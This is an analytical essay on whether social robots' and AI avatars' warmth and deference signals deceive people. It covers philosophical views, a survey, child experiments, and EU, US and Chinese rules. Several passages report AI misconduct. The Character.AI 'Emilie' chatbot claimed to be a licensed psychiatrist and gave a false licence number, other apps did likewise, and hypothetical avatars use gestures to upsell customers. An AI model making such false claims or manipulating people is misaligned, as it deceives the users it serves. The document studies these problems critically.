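A robot that serves coffee or sells kettles probably stays in the thin category. The same bow would be worse from a companion robot that had lived with somebody for three years and then recommended a 90-euro kettle on commission. Some professionals also have duties of loyalty, as lawyers do to their clients, and Danaher suggests extending these duties to robots or the people who control them.

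Danaher finds it ironic that we can explain why betrayal by a robot is especially bad only if the robot's friendliness was not fake to begin with, since nobody can betray a relationship that never existed.

The victim of a romance fraud can feel betrayed even though the fraudster faked the relationship from the first message, because the victim's trust was real and the fraudster abused it. So Danaher's argument against companion robots that spy on their users can hold even if ethical behaviourism fails.

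Sætra disputes the distinction, arguing that a robot that signals something it lacks also conceals what it is really like. If it holds its chin as if pondering, it hides that it had the answer at once, and if it fakes pain, it hides that nothing can hurt it. This is logically right, and it explains why the shop robot's bow fits two rows of the table. But some hidden facts matter more than others, and a useful test is what the person would do differently if they knew. Someone who learned about the camera would get dressed in another room, while someone who learned that the robot hadn't needed to ponder would probably do nothing differently.

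Hidden recording has happened in homes. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero et al., 2024) recounts a report that test versions of a Roomba robot vacuum captured images of children and of people on the toilet. Contractors labelled the images as training data, and some ended up in social media groups. The manufacturer, iRobot, said that the people had agreed to the recording in their user agreements. The vacuum had no eyes that it could turn away to suggest it wasn't watching. Its users apparently just didn't expect a floor cleaner to record them.

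### Feelings, coordination and performance

The psychologist Sherry Turkle has made the best-known case against simulated feeling. She allows that simulated thinking may be thinking, but insists that "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love" (quoted in Damiano and Dumouchel, 2018, *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*). In her fieldwork with children and elderly people, she found that social robots press what she calls our Darwinian buttons. A child wants to nurture the robot, and an old person remembers an old love. Both come to believe that the robot returns their affection, which it can't, and Turkle fears that such relationships will draw people away from human ones.

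Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, reports Sharkey and Sharkey's view that deception isn't harmful in itself, since a puppeteer also creates an illusion. They think it becomes harmful when it lures a child into a false relationship with a robot nanny, or leads parents to overestimate what the nanny can do. The second harm can occur whichever theory of feeling is right. A parent who leaves a toddler with a robot because it looks attentive makes the same kind of mistake as a pedestrian who trusts a robot's crouch, because both judge what the robot will do by how it looks.

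Damiano and Dumouchel reject the contrast between real and simulated emotion, which they compare to the old dispute over whether computers really think or only simulate thinking. On their account, as Danaher explains it, emotions are ways for agents to coordinate their actions. An emotional cue is true or false depending on how well it helps them coordinate, and it doesn't have to match an inner state. They add that people respond to a robot's emotional cues immediately, without first working out what it feels, so the response "does not require any false beliefs".

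The last step does not follow, because an immediate response can still leave somebody with a false belief about what will happen next. People who watched Nexi cross its arms expected it to give them fewer tokens, although the gestures had no connection with how it would play. Coordination is also a doubtful measure of truth when interests conflict. The first shop robot coordinates well with its customer, who relaxes, talks easily and buys a 90-euro kettle when they would have been happy with one for 25 euros. Danaher notes that the theory still leaves room to criticise cues that hide an ulterior motive, but finding that motive requires looking at something other than how smoothly the interaction went.

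Coeckelbergh would rather not use the language of deception. The argument starts from a proposal by the software designer Bruce Tognazzini that designers may create illusions as stage magicians do, provided they are honest about it outside the theatre. Coeckelbergh thinks this still separates illusion from reality too neatly. On Coeckelbergh's account, designers, users and machines all take part in a performance, and we should ask whether the performance and its consequences are good. A robot that mows the lawn may be a good performer, and one that acts as a friend may be acceptable for adults but not for young children. Coeckelbergh also asks who has the power to stage performances for whom, and would like users to have more of that power.

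This last question applies well to the kettle shop, which wrote a script the customer hasn't seen. It also exposes a weakness in Tognazzini's rule. An honest sign reading "this is a machine" would not help, because the customer already knows that. But it is hard to explain with Coeckelbergh's approach what is wrong with the first robot without mentioning that the customer expected one thing and got another, which is the old idea of deception in different words. Coeckelbergh concedes that the term "deception" might be worth keeping.

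In the earlier *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, Coeckelbergh split the complaint about emotional robots into three claims: that they intend to deceive, that their emotions are unreal, and that they pretend to be a kind of thing they are not. He argues that the first fails because present robots have no intentions, and their designers usually just want people to accept them. The second matters little, in his view, if people enjoy the interaction, as they enjoy films with talking rabbits. He thinks we should ask for emotions that suit the situation rather than authentic ones. He still advises designers who want people's trust to avoid robots that provoke these complaints. His defence of designers doesn't cover the kettle shop, which programmed the bow in order to sell expensive kettles.

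### A puppet that takes card payments

The psychologist Herbert Clark and the linguist Kerstin Fischer proposed another answer in 2023. They wanted to explain why people who know that a robot is a machine still talk to it as though it were someone. They argued that people treat a social robot as a depiction of a social agent, much as they treat a hand puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy. A child watching a puppet sees a piece of cloth, recognises it as a puppet, and imagines a crocodile at the same time. If customers see the shop robot this way, its bow deceives them no more than an actor's does, because they imagine a humble shop assistant while knowing that there isn't one.

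Critics have replied that people often treat robots as real social partners, not as pictures of partners. They also argue that a robot may in time become an agent in its own right, which a puppet never will. Sætra's idea of partial deception, which predates Clark and Fischer's article, raises a further difficulty. In partial deception, people know that the robot is a machine but can't help responding to it as if it were alive, whereas in full deception they believe that it is human or alive. Similarly, a poster of a pair of eyes can make people behave better although nobody thinks that the poster can see.

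The depiction view also has to explain how a pretend assistant can make a real sale. A puppet crocodile that bites a puppet policeman hurts nobody, but a customer who hears the depicted assistant say "whatever you prefer" is about to spend real money. The natural solution is to treat the shop as speaking through the robot, as a company speaks through an actor in an advertisement. The bow is then pretence, but the shop is making an implied promise about how the sale will go, and that promise can be false.

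Sætra reaches the same conclusion without comparing robots to puppets, arguing that when a robot deceives, a human is always the deceiver, even if the designers couldn't predict what the robot would do. The earlier *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* calls social robots "sycophantic" because designers choose the robots' behaviour to get the response they want from people. This is a broader sense of the word than in the last section.

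### One fact changed

None of these writers discusses a bowing kettle salesman, so the table applies their principles to one.

| View | The robot bows, then steers | The robot bows, then gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Danaher | Deception, because the bow is inconsistent with the selling, but hardly betrayal in a shop | No deception |
| Musiał | Deception, if the best explanation of the bow is that it disguises the selling | Probably none, though the shop's reasons still count |
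| Turkle | A show of regard that nobody feels, and a trick as well | Still a show of regard that nobody feels |
| Sharkey and Sharkey | Harmful, because the customer overestimates how far the robot serves them | Harmless for most adults |
| Kaminski and colleagues; Leong and Selinger | Dishonest, because a human cue hides a machine's sales target | Honest about the sale |
| Damiano and Dumouchel | Open to criticism if the bow hides a motive | Genuine, because it helps both sides coordinate |
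| Coeckelbergh | A bad performance that the shop controls | Probably a good one |
| Clark and Fischer | A pretend bow attached to a false promise by the shop | A pretend bow attached to a true promise |
| Sætra | The shop deceives the customer by means of the robot | Partial deception, if the customer responds to it as if it were alive |

Every view gives some reason to object to the first robot. They differ over the second, mostly because they interpret the bow differently. If it means "I will accept your choice", the second robot's bow is true, as a bow from a vending machine would be. If it means "I care what you want", it is false of both robots, because neither has a mind that could care.

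The first reading seems better for a shop. Human assistants routinely say "whatever you prefer" while thinking about something else, and customers don't feel cheated as long as the assistant sells them what they asked for. Turkle could reply that a human assistant might at least have cared. That is a reason to value human assistants, but a machine's inability to care doesn't give the customer a false belief that matters to buying a kettle.

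A designer can make a deference signal honest by changing what the robot does, but this is harder with warmth. Suppose the second robot said that it had been lonely all morning and was so glad of the company. Selling the customer any kettle they liked at cost price would not make that remark true. A claim to feel something depends on facts that, as the last section explained, nobody knows how to establish. Many warmth signals also imply something about conduct. People read a nurse robot's gentle voice partly as affection and partly as a promise to look after them, which the robot could keep.

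A robot whose bow is honest can still deceive people in another way. If the second robot gave way over the kettle while secretly filming customers' faces for an advertising company, it would still be deceiving them about the camera, even though it was honest about the sale. Giving way would even help it hide the filming, since people don't usually suspect a polite assistant of recording them.

### What 498 people thought

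Rosero and colleagues asked 498 people recruited online to judge Danaher's three forms of deception. Each person read one short story. In the external story, a care robot tells Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, that her husband will be home soon, although he died three years ago. In the hidden story, a housekeeping robot in a rented holiday home records video without the guest's knowledge. In the superficial story, a robot in a home goods shop helps a worker, Anita, carry a couch, and complains that it will be sore tomorrow and that they aren't paid enough. Anita tells it to stop and asks another worker to take over.

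Participants rated how much they approved of the robot's behaviour, from −100 to +100, and how deceptive it was, from 0 to 100. They also said whether it was deceptive and how they would justify it. The percentages are based on the published group sizes, which total 496.

| Story | Mean approval | Mean deceptiveness | Called it deceptive | Gave one of the common justifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
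| External: the dead husband | +22.7 | 62.4 | 55% | 58% |
| Hidden: the secret recording | −74.6 | 78.3 | 73% | 24% |
| Superficial: the sore muscles | −39.3 | 60.4 | 55% | 27% |

People found the lie to Maria and the complaint about sore muscles about equally deceptive, but their approval of the two differed by 62 points, so they don't treat "deceptive" as meaning "wrong". Many excused the lie because it spared Maria pain, which fits Isaac and Bridewell's view that a worthy purpose can justify deception. The robot's complaint also had a friendly purpose, and 44 people mentioned its wish to bond with its colleagues, but it left somebody else to deal with the couch.

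Between 20% and 23% of people chose "not sure" for each story, and the differences were not significant. Rosero and colleagues had predicted that more people would be unsure about the superficial story, because philosophers argue so much about such cases.

Participants also said whether anyone besides the robot had been deceptive. For the secret recording, only 20% said nobody else had, and 111 of 161 people named the property's owner or manager. For the other two stories, at least three quarters said nobody else had. Rosero and colleagues cite an argument by Gratch and Fast that people in power often cause harm through an intermediary because it deflects blame, and that artificial agents can serve this purpose. If a shop's bowing robot is pushy, customers may blame the robot and never consider the manager who set its targets.

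The survey supports Danaher's ranking of hidden deception as the worst, but not very strongly, because each form appeared in only one story. People would object to a secret camera in a holiday home even if it were inside a lamp. The housekeeping robot didn't avert its eyes or make any other display to hide the recording, so the story can't show whether a humanlike cue makes spying worse. Some participants also may not have had the intended behaviour in mind, since only 60% to 72% of each group named it explicitly when asked what they had been judging.

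The superficial story is also a poor guide to deference. It concerns pain, and showing pain signals a need for help, while bowing signals a willingness to let others have their way. People might forgive a false bow as mere politeness, or resent it more because it cost them 65 euros. Readers of the story are also told outright that the robot can't have feelings. This removes the uncertainty that ethical behaviourism is about, since Danaher asks what we should believe when all we have is the robot's behaviour.

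A better test for deference would use four versions of the kettle story. The robot would either bow or stand upright, and then either steer the customer or give way. If the bow lowered approval only when the robot steered, people would be objecting to the mismatch between the bow and the steering. If it lowered approval in both cases, their view would be closer to Turkle's. The version with an upright robot that steers would show how much people dislike the steering by itself.

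Surveys can settle some of this dispute. Danaher's definition refers to the expectations people usually attach to a signal, and a survey is a good way to identify them. But a survey can't establish whether a robot feels anything, or make a deception right because people approve of it. Danaher similarly notes that research in which people judged robots more by consequences than they judged humans describes the attitudes people have, not the ones they should have. In Rosero and colleagues' survey, healthy volunteers mostly approved of lying to Maria, but a person in Maria's position might disagree.

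Expectations can also change. Sætra mentions markets where sellers routinely name a price far above what they will accept. Buyers know this, so nobody feels betrayed. If every shop used robots that bowed and then pushed the expensive kettle, customers would learn to expect it. By Danaher's definition, the bow would gradually stop being deceptive because the shops had deceived people for long enough. Customers would then have no reason to believe the second robot's bow either, even though it meant what they had first assumed.

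## What do laws, standards and developers' own rules require?

Most rules on humanlike AI concern what a system tells people about itself, for instance that it is a machine or that it is a doctor. Few mention faces or posture. General consumer laws are the most likely to apply to a signal such as a lowered gaze, and legislators wrote them long before companies used avatars to sell things.

This section compares the rules by applying them to a hypothetical avatar that sells iron tablets for an online pharmacy with customers in Europe, the United States and China. The avatar offers a plain pack for 8 euros and a premium pack with the same dose for 40 euros, and both labels show the dose. It begins by telling each customer that it is an AI. When it shows the premium pack, it smiles, lowers its eyes and says that the choice is entirely the customer's but that this pack is very popular. It then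 asks whether to add one to the basket. Everything it says is true. The pharmacy chose the smile and the lowered eyes because they raised sales of the premium pack in its tests.

### Manipulation under the EU's AI Act

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned some uses of AI, including subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Such a technique can be a look or a tone of voice as well as a sentence. The ban applies to companies that sell an AI system and those that use it, and a breach can lead to a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover.

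A manipulative technique is illegal only if it aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The pharmacy's own tests suggest that some customers bought the premium pack because of the avatar's manner, but each lost only 32 euros. A regulator could try to add up the losses, because the article also covers significant harm to a group, and 100,000 such customers would lose 3.2 million euros in total. It is uncertain whether a court would accept that. The Act's preamble protects common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, that comply with other laws, so a court would probably first ask whether the avatar broke consumer law.

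A separate ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. It also applies only where there is significant harm, but the preamble mentions harm that accumulates over time. An avatar that looked disappointed every week until a customer with dementia bought more supplements would be a much stronger candidate for this ban than the pharmacy's avatar.

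The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, the amendment delayed the duties on high-risk systems and banned systems designed to generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Neither change affects how the Act treats an avatar's smile.

### What Europe requires an avatar to disclose

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. It usually would be obvious with a wheeled metal robot. People must be told clearly and no later than the first interaction. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (Goodwin, 2026) explains that these duties took effect on 2 August 2026 and apply whatever a system's risk category. FEDIL puts the maximum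 fine at 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The pharmacy's avatar complies with its opening sentence. (Whether that sentence changes how customers respond to the smile is a question for experiments.)

Article 50 also requires machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems placed on the market from 2 August 2026 had to comply at once, while older ones had until 2 December 2026. The marks help software recognise that a video is artificial, but a customer can't learn from them why the face in it is looking down. A physical robot's crouch needs no mark because it isn't audio, an image, video or text.

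Businesses must also tell people when they use a system that infers emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data. If the pharmacy used a webcam to time the avatar's smile to the customer's mood, it would have to disclose this. This duty is the closest Article 50 comes to regulating warmth signals, but it applies only because the system infers the customer's emotions. It would not apply if the avatar smiled on a timer.

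### Laws about companions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. It defines these as AI systems that people can talk to in ordinary language and that can meet their social needs, "including by exhibiting anthropomorphic features" and sustaining a relationship over time. An avatar's smile can therefore help bring it under the law. The law doesn't cover wordless robots, such as the cushion Qoobo, even if people become fond of them.

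An operator must make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be misled, and must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. An operator that knows a user is a minor must always tell the user that they are talking to an AI, remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take steps against sexually explicit material. None of these duties limits smiling. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or 1,000 dollars per violation, whichever is greater.

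SB 243 exempts bots used only for customer service. Urging people to buy a more expensive product may or may not count as customer service, but the pharmacy's avatar probably falls outside the law's definition of a companion chatbot anyway, because it forms no lasting relationship with customers. Another exemption, for voice-controlled speakers, applies only if the device is unlikely to provoke emotional responses and doesn't sustain a relationship, so the maker of a desk robot whose sad droop touches people would struggle to use it.

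In September 2026 California added rules for children that include time limits, built-in mental health resources, safety plans and alerts to parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The new law, SB 1119, also amends the section of SB 243 on disclosure and safety (LegiScan, 2026, *CA SB1119*).

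New York's companion law took effect earlier, on 5 November 2025. It covers systems that simulate a sustained humanlike relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Operators must have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. They must also tell users at the start of an interaction, and then at least every three hours, that they aren't communicating with a human. The opening notice is required no more than once a day. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to 15,000 dollars a day. This law, too, exempts systems that a business uses solely for customer service or product information.

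China published its final rules on humanlike AI services on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. According to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026), the rules apply to systems that imitate a human personality, including how a person thinks and talks, and keep up an emotional exchange with the user. Providers must assess a service's safety and report to the provincial internet regulator before launch, and again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*).

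The December 2025 draft explicitly covered interaction through text, images, audio and video, according to AI Spectrum India's *China releases draft rules for AI-powered human-like interaction services*. The draft would therefore have applied to an avatar's face and voice. It also prohibited "emotional traps" that lead users into unreasonable decisions, a description that fits some sales techniques. But the website Tech Jacks Solutions reports that the final version excludes customer service bots and productivity tools. If so, the pharmacy's avatar is outside China's rules as well.

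Legislators in all three places were worried mainly about dependence, especially among children. That is a reasonable priority, but a customer can also overspend in a single two-minute conversation with an avatar without becoming dependent on it.

### Would a white coat count?

If the pharmacy gives its avatar a white coat, the avatar displays a rank that governments regulate closely. A medical licence is an honest signal for the reason given in the first section. Writing "MD" after their name takes a doctor almost no effort, but an impostor who does it risks a fine or prison.

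The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, extends existing bans on misused professional titles to AI. Licensing boards can enforce these bans against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such titles in its advertising or operation. The law also forbids any "term, letter, or phrase" that implies that a licensed human is providing the AI's advice or care. Each use is a separate violation, so an operator whose avatar called itself "Doctor" to 1,000 customers could break the law 1,000 times.

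A plain white coat probably doesn't break the law, because it isn't a term, a letter or a phrase. Embroidering "MD" on the pocket would add letters, and a name badge reading "Dr Lee" would add a term, so either could break it.

The California Board of Psychology reads AB 489 more broadly in its *Legislative Advisory*, extending the prohibition to "other representations" that could make a consumer believe the AI is acting as a licensed professional. That would plainly include a coat. The law firm Epstein Becker Green suggests in *The AI Doctor Is Out* that the law could even cover a conversational tone. However, neither the board's advice nor the firm's commentary can add to the wording of the statute.

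The legislature also seems to have known how to write a wider rule. A California Legislature bill analysis notes that human health professionals may not use a misleading "statement, claim, or image" to offer their services. AB 489 has no equivalent to "image", even though the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew about avatars. Its *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) quotes a press report about social media videos in which lifelike AI avatars pose as medical experts to sell products. A court might conclude that the legislature meant to stop these videos and interpret the law broadly. But some of the title laws that AB 489 extends are criminal, and courts usually interpret unclear criminal laws narrowly.

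A doctor's coat could still matter as context. The sentence "I've looked at your symptoms and you need iron" implies much more about qualifications when the speaker is wearing one, and a licensing board could argue that it then implies a licence.

If the pharmacy discloses that the avatar is an AI, it would have a good defence under AB 489's ban on implied licences, because the ban refers to advice from "a natural person" and customers would know that no person is advising them. It could still break the title laws by calling the avatar a doctor.

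European law may be stricter about an avatar's white coat. EU rules on advertising medicines to the public prohibit references to recommendations by health professionals, and the rules on health claims for foods, including supplements, prohibit references to recommendations by individual doctors. An avatar that wears a white coat and recommends iron tablets comes close to breaking both rules, even if it never claims a professional title.

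### A psychiatrist called Emilie

The leading case so far concerns a chatbot's words. On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, where users can talk to millions of invented characters. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how an investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, introduced as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

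The investigator told the character Emilie that he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. He asked whether she could find out if medication would help, and she replied that this was within her remit as a doctor. She also said she had studied at Imperial College London. When he asked whether she was licensed in Pennsylvania, she said yes and gave an invalid licence number. By then users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

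The state accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence and wants a court order to stop it. The state doesn't have to prove that any patient was harmed. The company responded that its user-created characters are fictional and that every chat carries a disclaimer telling users not to rely on them for professional advice.

The disclaimer is a better defence for a wizard character, whose users know the magic isn't real, than it is in this case. The investigator asked a direct question that a worried patient might ask to find out whether the disclaimer applied, and the character gave a specific false answer. A general warning is weak protection against that. However, the investigator went looking for a psychiatrist and pressed the character for its credentials, so the conversation doesn't show how often ordinary users hear such claims or believe them.

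*As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that, like Emilie, characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI gave reporters false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers when asked. On some of these sites, the reporters first had to write a description of a doctor. Human impostors who did this would be committing fraud. A model playing a doctor has probably just learned that doctors have licence numbers, but the patient still gets a false one.

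Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Forty attorneys general then asked for consumer protections in any sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) lists their conditions, which include removing characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or attorneys. It also reports that Kentucky sued the company and its founders in January. The attorneys general's conditions are demands in a bankruptcy case, so they don't bind other companies.

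Some states have gone further and restricted the service itself. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. Where a state prohibits an AI from giving therapy at all, a regulator doesn't need to decide whether a couch, a soft voice or a pair of spectacles implied a qualification. But such a ban also stops a system that is honest about what it is and might help somebody who can't find a therapist.

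### Consumer law and the whole impression

Whether a claim is made in words matters much less in consumer law. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits businesses from deceiving the average consumer "in any way, including overall presentation", even with accurate information, if this is likely to change a buying decision. The harm doesn't have to be significant, so a loss of 32 euros is enough.

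In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. The Commission's 1983 policy on deception defines a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. Its policy on unfairness treats a small harm to many people as a substantial injury, so it fits the pharmacy's customers better than Article 5 of the AI Act does. California has similar laws on unfair competition and false advertising.

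A regulator could argue that when the avatar lowers its eyes and leaves the choice to the customer, it implies that it isn't pushing anything, although the pharmacy designed that gesture to push the more expensive pack. The pharmacy would reply that the avatar openly asks for the sale, that everybody expects a shop to promote its products, and that both labels show the same dose. The pharmacy probably has the stronger argument. Its tests show that the display affects sales, but so does bright packaging, and the regulator still has to identify a false belief that customers formed.

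The case would be much easier if the avatar claimed that the premium pack worked better. A seller willing to mislead people through an avatar's expressions will often have misled them in writing too, which may be why regulators rarely need to argue about a gaze.

The Federal Trade Commission has already acted against an unsupported claim of expertise by an AI service. DoNotPay advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. Under an order finalised in 2025, the company had to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence. The Commission didn't need a special law about AI lawyers, and it could take the same approach to a company that dresses its avatar in a white coat. It would have to show that customers took the coat to mean medical expertise and that this influenced what they bought.

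California's older bot law, from 2018, prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Because the pharmacy's avatar discloses its identity in its first sentence, the law doesn't stop it from lowering its eyes.

### Standards and developers' rules

Two voluntary standards come closer to addressing whether a machine's display matches what it will do. IEEE 7001, published by an international engineering association in 2022, defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 for autonomous systems, with separate levels for groups such as users, bystanders and accident investigators. At one of the higher levels for users, a person can ask the system what it would do in a given situation. If a pedestrian could ask a crouching robot "would you stop if I kept walking?", they would learn more from the answer than from the crouch,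 provided the answer came from the software that controls the robot's legs.

BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, first appeared in 2016. It lists deception, intentional or not, among the ethical hazards a designer should assess, and advises designers to avoid deceiving people through a robot's behaviour or appearance. This covers posture and gaze explicitly enough. But it is guidance, so the pharmacy could ignore it unless a customer's contract or another law required compliance. (It is also written for robots, though nothing stops an avatar's designer from borrowing it.)

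In its published constitution, Anthropic asks its language model, Claude, to avoid creating false impressions by any means, including true statements and selective emphasis. Claude may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude has something like emotions, Anthropic wants it to be able to express them in suitable settings and not to mask them systematically, though a professional setting may call for restraint. Operators can give Claude another name and personality, but it must not deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asks.

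The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models not to flatter users or steer them by psychological manipulation or by leaving out relevant facts. They also discourage confident claims about whether the model is conscious, so a model that followed them would not say it had been lonely all morning.

Under both documents, models should defer to legitimate instructions but be honest about disagreements. These rules govern a model's output, but in many avatars separate software controls the face. If the model chose a "deferential" tag to sell the premium pack, that choice would conflict with both companies' rules on manipulation. If the pharmacy's animator programmed the lowered eyes, the model might never receive any information about them.

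### The pharmacy's avatar, rule by rule

| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it cover posture, gaze and tone? | The pharmacy's avatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Companies that sell or use AI systems | Yes, if they are part of a manipulative technique | Probably no breach, as the harm to each customer is small |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Mainly companies that make AI systems | No | Complies |
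| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Only in deciding what counts as a companion | Probably outside the law |
| New York's companion law | Operators of AI companions | No | Outside the law |
| China's 2026 measures | Providers of continuous emotional interaction | Possibly, for companions | Apparently outside the rules |
| California's AB 489 | Developers and deployers of AI | Only words and letters, on a plain reading | No breach, and probably none with an unmarked coat |
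| California's 2018 bot law | Anyone using a bot to sell or to influence votes | No | Complies |
| EU and US consumer law | Businesses that sell to consumers | Yes, as part of the overall impression | A possible breach, but hard to prove |
| IEEE 7001 and BS 8611 | Whoever adopts them | BS 8611 does | May fall short of BS 8611 |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules | Their own models | Tone and any display the model chooses | A conflict only if the model chose the display to manipulate |

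The avatar most likely breaks no binding rule. General consumer laws could apply to its lowered eyes, but a regulator would have to prove what customers took that gesture to mean. None of the laws written for AI requires the pharmacy to show that the avatar's deferential manner matches how it acts.

### Should lawmakers close the gap?

The best argument for covering displays too is that firms can switch to them from words. An operator whose lawyers delete "Dr" from the script can put the avatar in a doctor's coat instead. AB 489 exposes operators to penalties if their avatars call themselves "Doctor", but a quack can still use the coat as easily as a hospital can. In the terms of the first section, the law separates honest from dishonest users of the title but not of the coat.

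Like the kettle shop, the pharmacy can see in its sales figures what no single customer can. Making the customer responsible for seeing through the display means relying on the person with the least information.

However, a court can't check a gesture against a register as it can a licence number. People may read lowered eyes as deference, shyness or attention to the keyboard, and the meaning varies between cultures. A law against "false deference" would leave designers guessing what it prohibited, and some would remove useful displays along with misleading ones. Human shop assistants also smile to sell things, often on their manager's instructions, and nobody proposes to prosecute them. In the United States, a broad ban would also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which gives commercial speech some protection unless it is misleading.

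These objections are much weaker for the coat, because its meaning is fairly clear when the wearer gives medical advice, and a regulator can check whether any licensed person is behind that advice. California's law for human professionals already includes the word "image", and the state could add it to AB 489, with an exception for obvious fiction.

Germany once had an even stricter rule. Its law on advertising medicines and treatments banned advertisements to the public from picturing people in the working clothes of health professions. In 2007 the country's highest civil court narrowed the ban to advertisements that could at least indirectly endanger health, and in 2012 the legislature repealed it. So a law can regulate the use of a doctor's coat, but a blanket ban also prevents a hospital from showing its own doctors in their coats. A ban limited to coats with no licensed professional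 behind them would avoid that problem.

A new offence covering the lowered eyes seems premature, because nobody has yet shown that this gesture, on an avatar that has disclosed what it is, makes people buy things they later regret. A smaller change would require companies to hand over their own tests when a consumer regulator investigates. The pharmacy could then keep using the gesture, but it would have to explain why it had chosen it.

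## Which design rules would make the displays informative?

Suppose a hospital is buying delivery robots that crouch when they meet someone in a corridor, and it wants patients to be able to rely on the crouch as a signal. The hospital could write any or all of four kinds of rule into the contract.

| Rule | What the maker has to do | What a patient can then learn from a crouch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
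| Disclose | Tell people that the robot is a machine and that its posture comes from a program | Nothing new about whether it will yield | The message may upset some people |
| Limit | Tone down the crouch or remove it | Little or nothing | The robot may frighten people |
| Tie to a real state | Let the robot crouch only once its planner has decided to give way | That the planner has decided to give way | Engineering work, and less control over how the robot looks |
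| Audit | Let an outsider count how often crouching robots give way | How far to rely on the crouch, if somebody publishes the result | Testing, repeated after software updates |

### Telling children that a robot feels nothing

Disclosure is usually the easiest rule to apply, and researchers have tested it on children several times. *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) reports a Dutch experiment in which 144 children aged 8 and 9 each spent about twelve minutes with the humanoid robot NAO. It chatted, told a story, danced and mimed sports for the child to guess, while an experimenter interrupted fourteen times. For half of the children, she explained what the robot lacked, for instance that it was made of plastic and wires and couldn't be happy or sad. At one point she turned the robot round, and it carried on talking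 with its back to the child. The other children heard unrelated remarks of the same length, on topics such as dragons in fairy tales.

The explanations led children to rate the robot as less alive (an average of 1.79, compared with 2.95 in the other group, on a five-point scale) and to trust it less (3.89 compared with 4.33, also out of five). But they felt almost as close to it (3.75 compared with 3.89). That difference could easily be due to chance, and the data are consistent with anything from a drop of about 0.4 to a rise of 0.1 in closeness.

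Earlier experiments found that explanations made little difference. Van Straten and colleagues suggest that those explanations focused on how robots work, and that a child can accept that people built and programmed a robot while still believing that it has feelings. In *The wizard and I* (2022), 168 children met a NAO robot, and some of them could see that a person was controlling it. The children who could see this considered the robot less autonomous and less humanlike, but trusted it as much and felt as close to it as the others did.

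In *Transparent robots* (2023), an experiment with 276 children aged 8 to 10, the robot gave the explanation itself, and this time both closeness and trust fell. Perhaps children take the explanation more seriously when it comes from the robot. The larger sample may also have revealed a small drop in closeness that the first experiment missed.

Less trust is not obviously an improvement. The trust questions in the 2020 experiment included whether the robot was honest and could keep a secret, but the experimenter had not said whether it recorded anything. Trust would presumably have fallen by the same 0.44 points whether the robot sent every conversation to its maker or stored nothing. A statement that is true of every robot can't help a child tell these two robots apart. "Your parents can listen to this later" would be more useful to a child with a secret than "I have no feelings".

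### Why informed people still respond

Adults who know what a robot is may still respond to it socially. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) examine this problem through the law of informed consent, which requires people to understand and absorb information as well as receive it. They argue that social robots trigger responses that begin in infancy, when babies follow a robot's gaze. People also get attached to film characters they know are fictional, so knowing that a robot's friendliness is artificial may not prevent attachment.

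Berzuk and colleagues also consider why people obey a robot that orders them to continue with dull tasks. In the file-renaming experiment, almost half obeyed, and some said they did so because they believed a robot couldn't respond to anything unexpected. Telling these people that it was only a machine would hardly have helped, since they obeyed because they already thought of it that way.

Consent can also fail before anyone meets the robot. Parents who want a robot to help their autistic child usually have to accept the company's terms or go without. They may not know what the robot can record, and the child is even less likely to know.

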